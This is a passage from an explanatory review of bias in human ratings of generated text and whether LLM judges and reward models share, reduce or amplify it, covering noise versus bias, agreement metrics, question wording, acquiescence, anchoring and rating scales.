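# Bias in human ratings of generated text, and whether AI judges inherit or reduce it

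## How people and models rate generated text, and what counts as bias

Language models write summaries, translations, answers and stories, most of which have no single correct version to check against, so researchers and companies use ratings to measure their quality. In human evaluation, people score or compare the texts. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to do the same. Researchers and companies use the ratings to decide which of two systems is better, and companies also train new models on them, so a persistent error in the ratings can end up in the models.

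Human raters and LLM judges both respond to cues, which are features of the text, the question or the setting that should not affect the rating under the stated criterion. When the criterion is accuracy, a confident tone is a cue, and so is a note naming the author. This has long been known about people, and psychologists have identified over 180 cognitive biases, according to *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024). LLM judges learned from human writing and often from human ratings, which raises the question of whether they share human raters' weaknesses.

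### Formats and raters

In pointwise rating, the rater scores one text alone, typically from 1 to 5. In pairwise rating, the rater chooses the better of two texts. Pointwise rating is convenient because each text needs only one score, but people find scales unintuitive and often disagree about what a 3 means. Choosing between two texts is easier, but it doesn't show whether either one is good, and the number of pairs grows quickly as texts are added. Six answers to one question, for example, make fifteen pairs.

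Raters are mostly crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit online and pay per task and who usually have no training in the subject, or experts such as professional translators. Careful human rating is expensive. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites an accuracy check that took an annotator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 for each 300-word text. LLM judges are appealing because they cost far less. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 19,500 pairwise verdicts cost under $7 with a cheap model and about $82,000 with people.

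An LLM judge takes a prompt containing an instruction, a question and one or two responses, and returns a score or a choice. A reward model gives a text a numerical score without such instructions. Developers train it on pairs of texts labelled to show which one was preferred, adjusting the model until preferred texts get higher scores. In the usual formula, the probability that a labeller prefers text A to text B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the texts' scores, so if A scores one point higher, the labeller has a 73% chance of preferring it. If labellers favoured long answers merely for being long, the model will add points for length. "Automated judge" covers LLM judges, reward models and any other model that rates text.

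### Why human ratings became the reference

Before LLM judges, most automatic metrics counted how many word sequences an output shared with a reference text that a person had written for the same input. This rewards surface similarity, but a good summary can use none of the reference's phrases. Researchers tested these metrics by correlating their scores with human ratings. The correlations were often weak, and researchers concluded that they still needed human raters. As Gehrmann and colleagues point out, this reasoning treats human ratings as the ground truth, and developers then used the same ratings to train new metrics.

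LLM judges, like human raters, are tested by how often they agree with people. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) credits this result with making LLM judges popular. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that people agree with each other about as often.

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) measured how common LLM judges have become. They collected 14,171 papers from four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, used language models to extract each paper's evaluation methods, and analysed the 3,334 papers on the thirty most common text-generation tasks. Fewer than 1% of these used an LLM judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. On 110 papers that people also annotated, the models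 matched the human annotations 95% of the time on the use of LLM judges and 90% on human evaluation. These error rates exceed the three-point gap between the two methods in 2025, so LLM judges may not have overtaken human evaluation in exactly that year. But the errors are too small to explain the rise in LLM judging from under 1% to 46%.

After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to also report human evaluation. Researchers often don't compare the two, however. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a judge against human ratings, roughly a third of those that used a judge. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of papers on long-form text, found LLM judges in half of its hand-annotated papers. A fifth of the papers with LLM judges used them on some qualities that no person had rated.

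### Bias and noise

A rating can be wrong because of noise, which averaging reduces, or bias, which needs a different remedy. A rating can be written as r = q + b + e, where q is the quality of the text under the criterion, b is the bias that a cue causes, and e is noise, which varies from one rating to the next. Averaging n ratings reduces the noise to about σ/√n, where σ is its standard deviation. With σ = 1 on a five-point scale, averaging a hundred ratings reduces the noise to about a tenth of a point. If a confident tone adds b = 0.3, that error stays in the average no matter how many ratings are collected.

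Human ratings are noisy. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 65% of users changed a rating when they rated the same item again after a short interval. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) draws on measurement theory from the social sciences. That theory links noise to reliability, which is whether a procedure gives the same result twice, and bias to validity, which is whether the result reflects the concept being measured.

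The distinction between random error and bias matters more for models than for people. People lean in different directions, so averaging a panel's ratings cancels some of their bias. Averaging a hundred runs of one model is more like averaging a hundred answers from one person, which removes the randomness but leaves the bias. Adding other models helps only to the extent that their biases differ. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than the human annotators did. Yet even GPT-5.5, the judge closest to the human annotators, had a correlation of only 0.33 with their ranking.

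Researchers separate bias from noise with a matched test, in which they change only the cue and compare the ratings before and after. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this test for LLM judges. The consistency rate, which captures noise, is how often a judge gives the same verdict twice on unchanged texts. The robustness rate is how often its verdict stays the same after one response is rewritten to insert the cue. On fact-related questions, GPT-4o repeated its verdict 99.8% of the time when the texts were unchanged but only 69.9% of the time when the rewriting added emotional language, so noise accounts for almost none of the drop.

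The robustness rate counts changed verdicts in either direction alike, so it doesn't show which way a cue shifts them. Soumik instead uses a signed score, which is the share of verdicts for the text with the cue minus the share for the text without it, on pairs with equivalent content. A judge that picks the text with the cue in 60% of pairs, picks the text without it in 20% and declares a tie in the rest scores +0.4.

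It is hard to change only one feature of an answer. A rewrite that makes an answer sound confident may also make it longer, and then length could explain a change in its rating. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) therefore drops pairs from its tests when the rejected text is more than twice as long as the chosen one, except where length is the cue being tested. People who have read the first version also remember it, so researchers usually give the two versions to different people at random.

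### A preference is a bias only against a criterion

Suppose two answers contain the same facts, one in running prose and one as a bulleted list, and raters choose the list 65% of the time. If they were asked which answer is more accurate, the 15 points above an even split are bias, since the facts are identical. But the same 65% may accurately reflect how readable the list is if they were asked which answer is easier to read. The ratings alone don't show whether the preference is bias. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use LLM judges, therefore treats a judge's score as valid only in relation to a defined concept it is meant to measure.

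Researchers often don't define the quality they ask people to rate. Gehrmann and colleagues report that an earlier review by Howcroft and colleagues examined 478 evaluation questions, of which 279 did not define the criterion and 98 did not name it. Different papers used "fluency" for fifteen different criteria. The design of public voting sites creates the same problem. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, acknowledges that on open-ended prompts a bias toward a style can hardly be distinguished from what users really want.

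People can also prefer the option that serves them less well. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment on computer menus in which participants preferred a two-level menu although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a single level. A rater who chose the two-level menu would correctly identify what people like but misjudge which menu works better.

One way to identify bias in AI judges is to compare their preferences with people's. Soumik found that four of five LLM judges chose text with markdown formatting (headings, bold type, bullet points) over plain prose in 73% to 97% of pairs with the same content, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. Soumik concludes that the judges are biased and that the formatting does not really improve readability. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the human figure comes from 30 pairs, too few to distinguish 57% from an even split.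 The argument also assumes that the annotators' choices are a fair measure of readability, which is in doubt elsewhere.

Even an excellent judge can produce biased results if the question it is given doesn't match what the researchers want to measure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of AI agents working together, in which the researchers wanted to count falsehoods that an agent asserted. The judge's question covered any statement incompatible with the facts, so the judge penalized agents for reporting a teammate's mistake. Because this mismatch was tied to the difference between set-ups that the study was testing, it biased the comparison. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored them the same way.

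### What agreement hides

The usual evidence for an LLM judge is that it agrees with people, but agreement cannot reveal a bias that the judge and people share. Suppose human raters compare 100 pairs of answers for accuracy, and one answer in each pair uses a list. The list answer is more accurate in 50 pairs, and the raters choose correctly in all of them. In 20 of the other 50, they choose the less accurate answer because it uses a list.

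Judge A has the same weakness as the people. It also gets 20 pairs wrong, including 18 that the people got wrong. It disagrees with them on only four of the 100 pairs, so its agreement with humans is 96%. Judge B gets every pair right, so it disagrees with the people on the 20 pairs they got wrong, and its agreement is 80%. A researcher who picks the judge with the higher agreement will pick the worse one, and collecting more ratings from the same kind of people will only make the researcher more confident in that choice.

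High agreement can also hide a fault that only the judge has, if the fault affects few enough answers. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test using riddles from many cultures, individual LLM judges agreed with human annotators on whether an answer was correct about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.79 to 0.81, against 0.80). Yet the judges rejected 25% to 29% of answers that were valid but different from the expected one, compared with about 5% of plainly correct answers. The judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors, so a second judge would not have caught most of them.

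How well an LLM judge agrees with humans can depend on which humans rated the text. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used one LLM judge to score 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated. The judge's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. One crowdworker's scores correlated 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowd ratings were not random. The experts' scores predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did, so a weak judge does not explain the low correlation. Both panels were reliable by the usual standards (0.79 and 0.83 on coherence, where 1 is perfect), so reliability could not show which panel measured the right thing. The crowd's scores varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, which makes them useless for ranking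 systems, though Narayanan does not conclude that the experts were right.

### Comparing the human shift with the judge shift

A better comparison runs the same matched test on both. Let h be the change in human ratings when the cue appears, and j the change in the judge's ratings. If people choose an answer in 50% of comparisons when it is plain prose and in 60% when the same content is a list, h = +10 percentage points. Four outcomes are possible when the judge shifts in the same direction, or when people hardly shift at all:

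| Outcome | Human shift h | Judge shift j |
|---|---|---|
| Inherit: about as large as the human shift | +10 | +10 |
| Reduce: smaller | +10 | +3 |
| Amplify: larger | +10 | +25 |
| Add: present where humans show almost none | +1 | +15 |

"Inherit" here describes the size of a shift, not its cause. A reward model may have learned its shift from human labels, while an LLM judge may have a shift of the same size for another reason. The sign also matters. If h = +10 and j = −8, the judge's error is smaller than the human one but in the opposite direction. A researcher who reported only magnitudes would call that an improvement and miss the new bias.

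These labels are unreliable when samples are small. With 200 independent choices for each version of a text, and rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on a shift is about ten points in either direction, as large as the human shift in the table. With 2,000 choices per version, it falls to about three points. Collecting that many choices costs much more with people than with a model, so h is usually the less precise of the two numbers.

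Comparing human and model ratings also requires giving people and models the same texts, question and format, which researchers have not always done. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how three later papers used SummEval, a collection of rated summaries that Narayanan also used. The original raters saw five summaries at once and scored them from 1 to 5. The later papers showed their judges single summaries or pairs, on scales ranging from 1 to 3 up to 1 to 100, and only one kept the original definition of fluency.

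### Whose ratings should be the standard

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when h and j differ. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) argues that a true gold standard has to come from people, because a search result is relevant only if it helps a person with a task. Statistical corrections of judge scores usually treat human labels as true as well. But the argument is weaker for paid raters, who have no task of their own to finish. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) takes the argument further and ranks tests with real users highest.

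Others point out that AI judges can be more consistent than people. Feng and colleagues collected two verdicts on each pair of answers, one for each order of presentation, and counted how often the verdicts differed. People's verdicts differed on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones, compared with 7.2% and 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human rates are inflated, though, because different people judged the two orders, so ordinary disagreement between them counts as inconsistency. Even so, only three of the thirteen models did better than people on the hard pairs, one of them barely. Consistency also reflects noise rather than bias, so Judge A in the invented example could be perfectly consistent and still biased.

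The remaining position is that human raters and AI judges are both flawed and need separate testing. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that a correlation with human ratings supports a judge only if those ratings are valid, which the field has rarely established. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) adds that a gap between the two may come from a bias in the judge, a bias in the people, or a difference that isn't a bias in either. It also warns developers that if people and the judge both favor some feature, removing that preference from the judge alone can widen the gap between them. A developer who measures only agreement would then conclude that the change had made the judge worse.

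## How the question is worded

Studies that use human ratings often don't report the question that raters were asked. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, randomly sampled 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that used human evaluation, only eight reported the wording of their questions. Wording matters because people can answer differently when a researcher asks for the same thing in different words, which is called a framing effect.

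Suppose a researcher asks raters to compare sentence A, from a new system, with sentence B, from an older one. The question "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" implies that A is more fluent, and Schoch and colleagues expect it to make raters look for strengths in A. Asking how the two sentences compare in fluency favors neither.

Instructions can also reveal what the researcher hopes to find, and participants may then give the answers that support it. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics. In another of the paper's examples, a researcher's system rewrites sentences in a formal style and always ends them with a period. The instructions tell raters that periods are more formal than exclamation marks. Raters can then tell which answers the researcher expects, and crowdworkers have an extra reason to comply because the researcher pays them. Sample sentences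 in the instructions could have a similar effect if they happen to resemble the system's output.

Schoch and colleagues wrote an opinion paper and did not test these hypothetical examples on raters. Their best support for demand characteristics is a 2012 study by Dell and colleagues, in which participants tended to prefer the interactive computer system they knew the interviewer had developed, even when it was the worse one. The fluency example has weaker support. It rests on Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses, but a question about fluency involves neither.

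Biased wording does the most harm when it favors one of the texts being compared. The question "How much more fluent is sentence A?" would help only A, so the comparison would include the whole error. If a wording raises every score by 0.3 points, the ranking of the two systems stays the same. A shift that affects every text still matters when the result is a rate, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that raters consider toxic.

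### Tests on human annotators

Survey researchers have known for decades that wording changes answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) give the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertising on television. They add that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording than factual ones. Their experiment tested whether the design of a labelling task similarly affects people who label text for training AI.

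Kern and colleagues recruited 917 crowdworkers and randomly assigned each to one of five screen layouts. Everyone read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language and labelled up to 50 tweets from the same set of 3,000. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
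| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The layout changed the share of tweets labeled hate speech by up to 6.7 points and the share labeled offensive language by up to 7.4. Annotators applied each label least often when both were on one screen, perhaps because a person in a hurry can tick one box and move on. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common in practice, since it takes the fewest clicks. People who assessed offensive language in their first pass through the tweets found more of it than people who assessed it in their second, although fatigue may explain the difference.

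The size of these effects varies between studies. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues describe, annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when the question about it came first and in 39.3% when it came second, a gap of 7.3 points. In the newer experiment the gap is 1.4 points (29.6% against 28.2%). The effect runs in the same direction in both, but the sizes differ too much for the earlier result to have been used to correct the later one.

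Automated judges can pick up such differences in training. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout. The models trained on the one-screen labels were the least accurate at detecting offensive language (77% on a measure that weights both classes equally, compared with 79% to 80% for the others). Their predictions also differed most from the other models' predictions. The pattern was less clear for hate speech.

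This experiment shows that a detail of how researchers ask, in this case the arrangement of the questions, can shift human labels by several points. It doesn't test the fluency example, because it didn't vary a leading phrase and the texts were tweets rather than machine output.

There is also evidence from a different task that sample texts in instructions influence crowdworkers. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written test questions after reading a few samples. On average, 73% of a dataset's samples followed one pattern, and so did 61% of the items collected. In a dataset about the duration of events, every sample used the phrase "How long", and so did 88% of the crowdworkers' questions. The dominant pattern was much rarer when the instructions for two of the datasets contained no samples. Because these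 crowdworkers were writing questions rather than rating text, the result makes Schoch and colleagues' worry about sample sentences more plausible but doesn't show how much such samples would change a score.

### Opposite questions for AI judges

An LLM judge calculates how likely each possible next word is, given everything in its prompt, including the question. When "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely, a small change in wording can change the verdict. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) labelled business texts with different prompts, definitions and models, and the results varied by 12 to 85 percentage points. Because the model also changed, that range doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

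In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wording by asking 14 LLM judges each question in two opposite forms, such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A judge that says yes to one form should say no to the other. The 3,300 items covered four tasks: detecting toxic comments, checking grammar, checking whether answers are true, and deciding whether a chatbot's response gave usable help with a prohibited goal.

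The study measures inconsistency as the share of items on which a judge gives the same answer to both forms. It measures a judge's lean toward yes as the average share of yes answers across the two forms, minus 50%. Hwang and colleagues call this lean acquiescence bias, the survey researchers' term for people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. For example, if a judge answers yes to both forms on 6 items out of 100, no to both on 2, and gives opposite answers on the other 92, its inconsistency is 8%. It answers yes 52% of the time, so its lean toward yes is 2 percentage points.

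GPT-5 gave one of the double yeses when judging a response to a request for a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. Asked whether the response gave concrete guidance that would enable this goal, GPT-5 said yes, because the response described the game's format, missions and weapons. Asked whether the response avoided giving such guidance, GPT-5 also said yes, because the description was generic and lacked concrete steps. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, so a researcher who had used only one form of the question would have had no reason to doubt it.

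Every judge gave contradictory answers on some items. GPT-5-mini had the lowest average inconsistency, 5.7%, and Llama 3.2 1B had the highest, 66%, which is worse than the 50% expected from coin flips. Larger models were mostly more consistent, but Qwen 2.5 14B gave contradictory answers on 71% of the toxicity items, compared with 6% for the 7B model from the same family.

Random variation between runs explains little of this, at least for the best judge. When Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts, its verdicts differed on only 0.8% of items.

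All four OpenAI models leaned toward no, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. All four Llama models leaned toward yes, by up to 2.4 points, though the smallest Llama model's lean is too small to distinguish from zero. A lean near zero doesn't mean that wording has no effect, because that model contradicted itself more than any other but answered yes to both wordings about as often as it answered no to both. The Qwen models were mixed, and the 3B version leaned toward no by 18 points.

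Answering no to both questions may be defensible in some cases, since a half-correct answer is arguably neither truthful nor untruthful. Answering yes to both is harder to justify. It could come from a tendency to agree or from a failure to process the negative, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

Asking the question in both forms can also correct the overall rate. Suppose 30% of texts are toxic and a judge answers yes 5 percentage points too often to any question. Asked whether each text is toxic, the judge answers yes for 35%. Asked whether each text is non-toxic, it answers yes for 75%, which implies that 25% are toxic. Averaging 35% and 25% gives the correct 30%. This works only if the bias toward yes is equally strong in both forms, and it doesn't settle which of two contradictory verdicts on a particular text is right.

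In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested whether three models' preferences changed when they were asked which of two texts was worse instead of which was better. When a model picked the worse text, they counted the other as its preference. These were decision models, a new type that returns a choice, a score or a set of probabilities without writing any text. The whole study collected 702,000 judgments on 9,000 items, which included jokes and other humorous texts, chatbot answers, and summaries. Each condition changed how the request presented the texts, such as their order or a note about the author, but left the texts themselves alone. Agrawal and Mamidi also sent the original request four more times to measure noise.

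When asked which of two summaries was better, Clef Flash, a model from Cloudflare, agreed with human preferences on 74% of pairs. Asking which was worse cut its agreement by 23.36 points, to about 51%, which is close to guessing. On chatbot answers, it chose the same text as both more helpful and less helpful in 68% of pairs. Random variation doesn't explain this, because repeating the original request unchanged altered only about 3% of its choices. The model appears to have often picked the text it judged better even when asked for the worse one.

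The other two models did much better. Asking for the worse summary lowered agreement with people by 4.5 points for Jev, a model from TypeSafe, and had no clear effect for Perplexity Decider. But Perplexity Decider's preference changed on 11% of the summary pairs, although it had never changed when the request was repeated unchanged.

Neither study tested its reversed questions on people. The results show a fault in the AI judges, but human raters might also contradict themselves on some of these items.

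### Whether models share people's tendency to say yes

Survey questions allow a closer comparison between people and models, because researchers have measured how wording changes people's answers. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the human tendency to agree has an effect of about 10%. Some models also lean toward yes but others don't, and the result can depend on which questions a researcher compares.

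Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) were the first to test models for this tendency. They found no consistent human-like pattern, and the models also reacted to wording changes that don't affect people. The researchers turned choices between two options into yes/no questions by adding phrases such as "wouldn't you say". Braun objects to this method because a yes to a negative question can be ambiguous. The test also covered only 176 questions and used models from the generation of Llama 2 and GPT-3.

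Braun ran another test with five newer models and 7,602 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. These questions are closer to judging than survey questions are, because each concerns a text rather than the model's opinions. One wording was neutral and offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". In other wordings, Braun asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed that it was valid.

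In English, all five models said yes to an option less often than they chose it in a neutral question. GPT-4o chose the first option in 63% of the neutral questions but said yes to it in only 37% of the yes/no versions. People would be expected to move toward yes. Braun also found that four of the five models said no to the "disagree" question more often than they chose the second option in the neutral one. Braun concludes that models lean toward the word "no", whatever it means. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

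The first of these findings is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the second. Answering no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so the number of no answers should be compared with the number of times the model chose "valid", the first option in the neutral wording. GPT-4o chose "valid" 2,129 times but answered no to the "disagree" question only 1,476 times, so it said yes more often than expected from its neutral choices. The other four models did too.

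The calculation that Hwang and colleagues used also works on Braun's counts. "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree" are opposites, so a consistent model's percentages of yes answers to the two questions should add up to 100%.

| Model (English questions) | Yes to "Do you agree" | Yes to "Do you disagree" | Lean toward yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +13 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +10 points |
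| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +14 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −1 point |

By this measure, four of the five models lean toward yes, by amounts close to the human estimate. The two Llama models and GPT-4o lean in the same directions as in Hwang and colleagues' study, though the Llama models lean much more strongly here. That may be because Braun's models had to answer in one word, while Hwang and colleagues told theirs to reason first.

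The neutral wording may explain why the two comparisons give different results. It always listed the same option first, so a preference for the first option would inflate that option's count and make the yes/no wordings look biased against it. The agree/disagree pair avoids this problem but depends on the models interpreting "disagree" correctly. Braun's data therefore don't establish a lean toward answering no, and they are only weak evidence that models share the human lean toward answering yes.

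In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave nine models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and varied the wording and the answer options. They report that the models matched some known human response biases but not others. Paraphrasing a question changed the answers of every model, including the larger ones, which were otherwise more stable.

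The comparison with the most direct human data suggests that models tend to agree more than people do. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, who responded to 68 statements about their work. They gave models the profiles of 100 of these people, including age, education and position, and asked for the answers each person would give. Thirteen of the statements run in the opposite direction to the rest, so the survey can separate a tendency to agree with everything from a real opinion.

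In both available forms, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna agreed more than the employees did. The gap was 0.53 standard deviations of the human scores when the model wrote its answers as text, and 1.48 when it ran as a decision model. If the human scores follow a bell curve, the larger gap means the average simulated employee agreed more than about 93% of the real ones. In a judge, this would count as amplifying a human bias, although imitating an employee is a different task from rating a text. The answer format may not have caused the difference between the two forms, because they also received their prompts in different languages, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could not confirm that both ran the same underlying model.

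## Reference scores, rating scales and other people's verdicts

Raters often see a number or a verdict before they give their own, such as a sample answer's score or someone else's label. Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to shift toward a value seen beforehand. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes how the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune. Participants saw the wheel stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. They guessed 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65. The usual explanation is that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little.

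The number on the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, so any movement towards it was an error. In text evaluation, an anchor such as a previous score or a colleague's label usually carries some information about the text, so a rater who moves towards it may be using evidence sensibly.

### A reference reply with a score of 100

Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested anchoring on 77 crowdworkers who rated chatbot replies. Each person read 50 short conversations and rated three replies to each for readability and coherence, using any numbers they chose. About half of them also saw a reference reply, taken from the original conversation, which the researchers had scored 100 on both qualities. The researchers also varied whether the two questions appeared on one screen or on separate screens,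 which made four groups of 18 to 22 people.

| Questions | Reference reply | Average rating | Consistency on readability | Consistency on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | Withheld | 58.9 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Both on one screen | Shown | 72.9 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| One per screen | Withheld | 61.3 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| One per screen | Shown | 69.0 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The reference reply moved the average towards 100 by 14 points in one layout and 8 in the other. It also made raters more consistent in three of the four comparisons. Consistency here is the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when different raters' scores for the same text vary much less than scores for different texts.

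A bias can make ratings more consistent, although researchers usually take high consistency as a sign of good ratings. Suppose three people would give a reply 40, 60 and 80 on their own, but seeing a reference score of 100 moves each rating halfway towards it, to 70, 80 and 90. The gap between the highest and lowest rating has halved, while the average has risen from 60 to 80. If the right score was 60, the average is now 20 points too high, even though the raters agree more.

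It isn't certain that this happened in the experiment. Without a reference, people weren't told what a rating of 60 meant, so neither average can be called the correct one. The reference gave everyone a common unit, which is a legitimate reason for ratings to become more consistent. A uniform pull towards 100 would shrink the differences between replies as well as those between raters, so the intraclass correlation would hardly change. The common unit or example probably explains more of the rise in that correlation than the pull does. Santhanam and colleagues showed the number and the example reply together, so they could not tell which mattered.

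The groups were also small enough that a few unusual raters could have produced a figure like 0.15. The researchers had trained the chatbots on Reddit conversations, using simple models of a type known for dull, generic replies. People rating today's fluent answers may respond to a reference differently.

### Scored examples and earlier scores in a judge's prompt

Developers often put a reference answer in an LLM judge's prompt as well. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five judges score about 4,800 responses on a scale of 1 to 5, first without a reference answer and then with one that had a stated score. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the response they were judging a similar score, much as the crowdworkers had moved towards 100.

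A reference with the full 5 points changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and the dataset, but it also brought the judges' scores about as close to human scores as any version of the prompt did. Many of the changes were probably corrections, because a perfect answer shows the judge what to look for. *Justice or Prejudice?* and similar studies count changed verdicts as a sign of bias, and by that measure one of the best prompts here would have looked biased. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) deliberately uses anchoring by putting a scored example in the prompt to keep the judge's scale steady from one question to the next.

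Kapetanovic and colleagues tested eight LLM judges with an anchor that carried no information about the text. The judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 counted as acceptable. In one version, the prompt also said that the text was a revision, gave the attempt number and stated a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with this prompt. Average scores fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of acceptable scores fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1.

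A number drawn at random contains no information about the text, so the drop is an error in the scores. It is weaker evidence of anchoring as psychologists use the term, because the judges could not know that the previous score was random. A person who reads that an earlier reviewer gave an essay 2 out of 5 might reasonably look harder for faults. The size of the previous score also mattered less than anchoring would predict, at least for one story that GPT-4.1 scored. The first digit of the story's score went from usually 5 to almost always 4, whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, by contrast, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the previous score. Calling the story a revision, without giving a previous score, lowered its average from 5.0 to 4.8, so the number did not cause all of the drop.

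Telling the judge to ignore the earlier score didn't reliably help. On the same summary, GPT-4.1's drop was 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning to disregard previous scores, and 0.63 with an instruction to reason step by step.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels instead of scores, using marketing messages that people had sorted into compliant, borderline and prohibited. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these when it was given the message alone and 11% when it was also given the wrong label. The warning seemed to work in this task. On messages that the older model had labelled correctly, a wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about eight points with the ordinary prompt but did not lower it with the warning. The simplest remedy is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt when the judge doesn't need them.

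### Scales from 0 to 5, 10 and 100

The rating scale itself gives raters reference numbers, and a person who thinks an answer is fairly good may place it relatively higher on one scale than on another. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected ratings of 150 items from twelve graduate students and six LLMs. The items came in equal numbers from six standard tests covering toxic language, moral choices, sentence similarity, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers. Every rater scored every item on three scales and could use fractions, so the scales differed only in range.

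| Scale | Agreement among people | Agreement among LLMs | Agreement between the two averages | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The agreement figures are again intraclass correlations. Here they are lower when one group gives higher scores than the other, even if both rank the items in the same order. The figures within each group are so high because they measure the reliability of the whole group's average.

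People and LLMs agreed most on the scale from 0 to 5 and least on the scale from 0 to 10, but the differences are small. With 150 items, each figure in the fourth column has a margin of error of roughly 0.04 to 0.06, so the advantage of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 could be due to chance. The 0 to 5 scale was best for four of the six tests, 0 to 10 for chatbot answers and 0 to 100 for sentence similarity. The students' ratings on the three scales aren't fully independent, because a student who remembered an earlier score could anchor on it. Li, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the items and the order of the scales to limit this.

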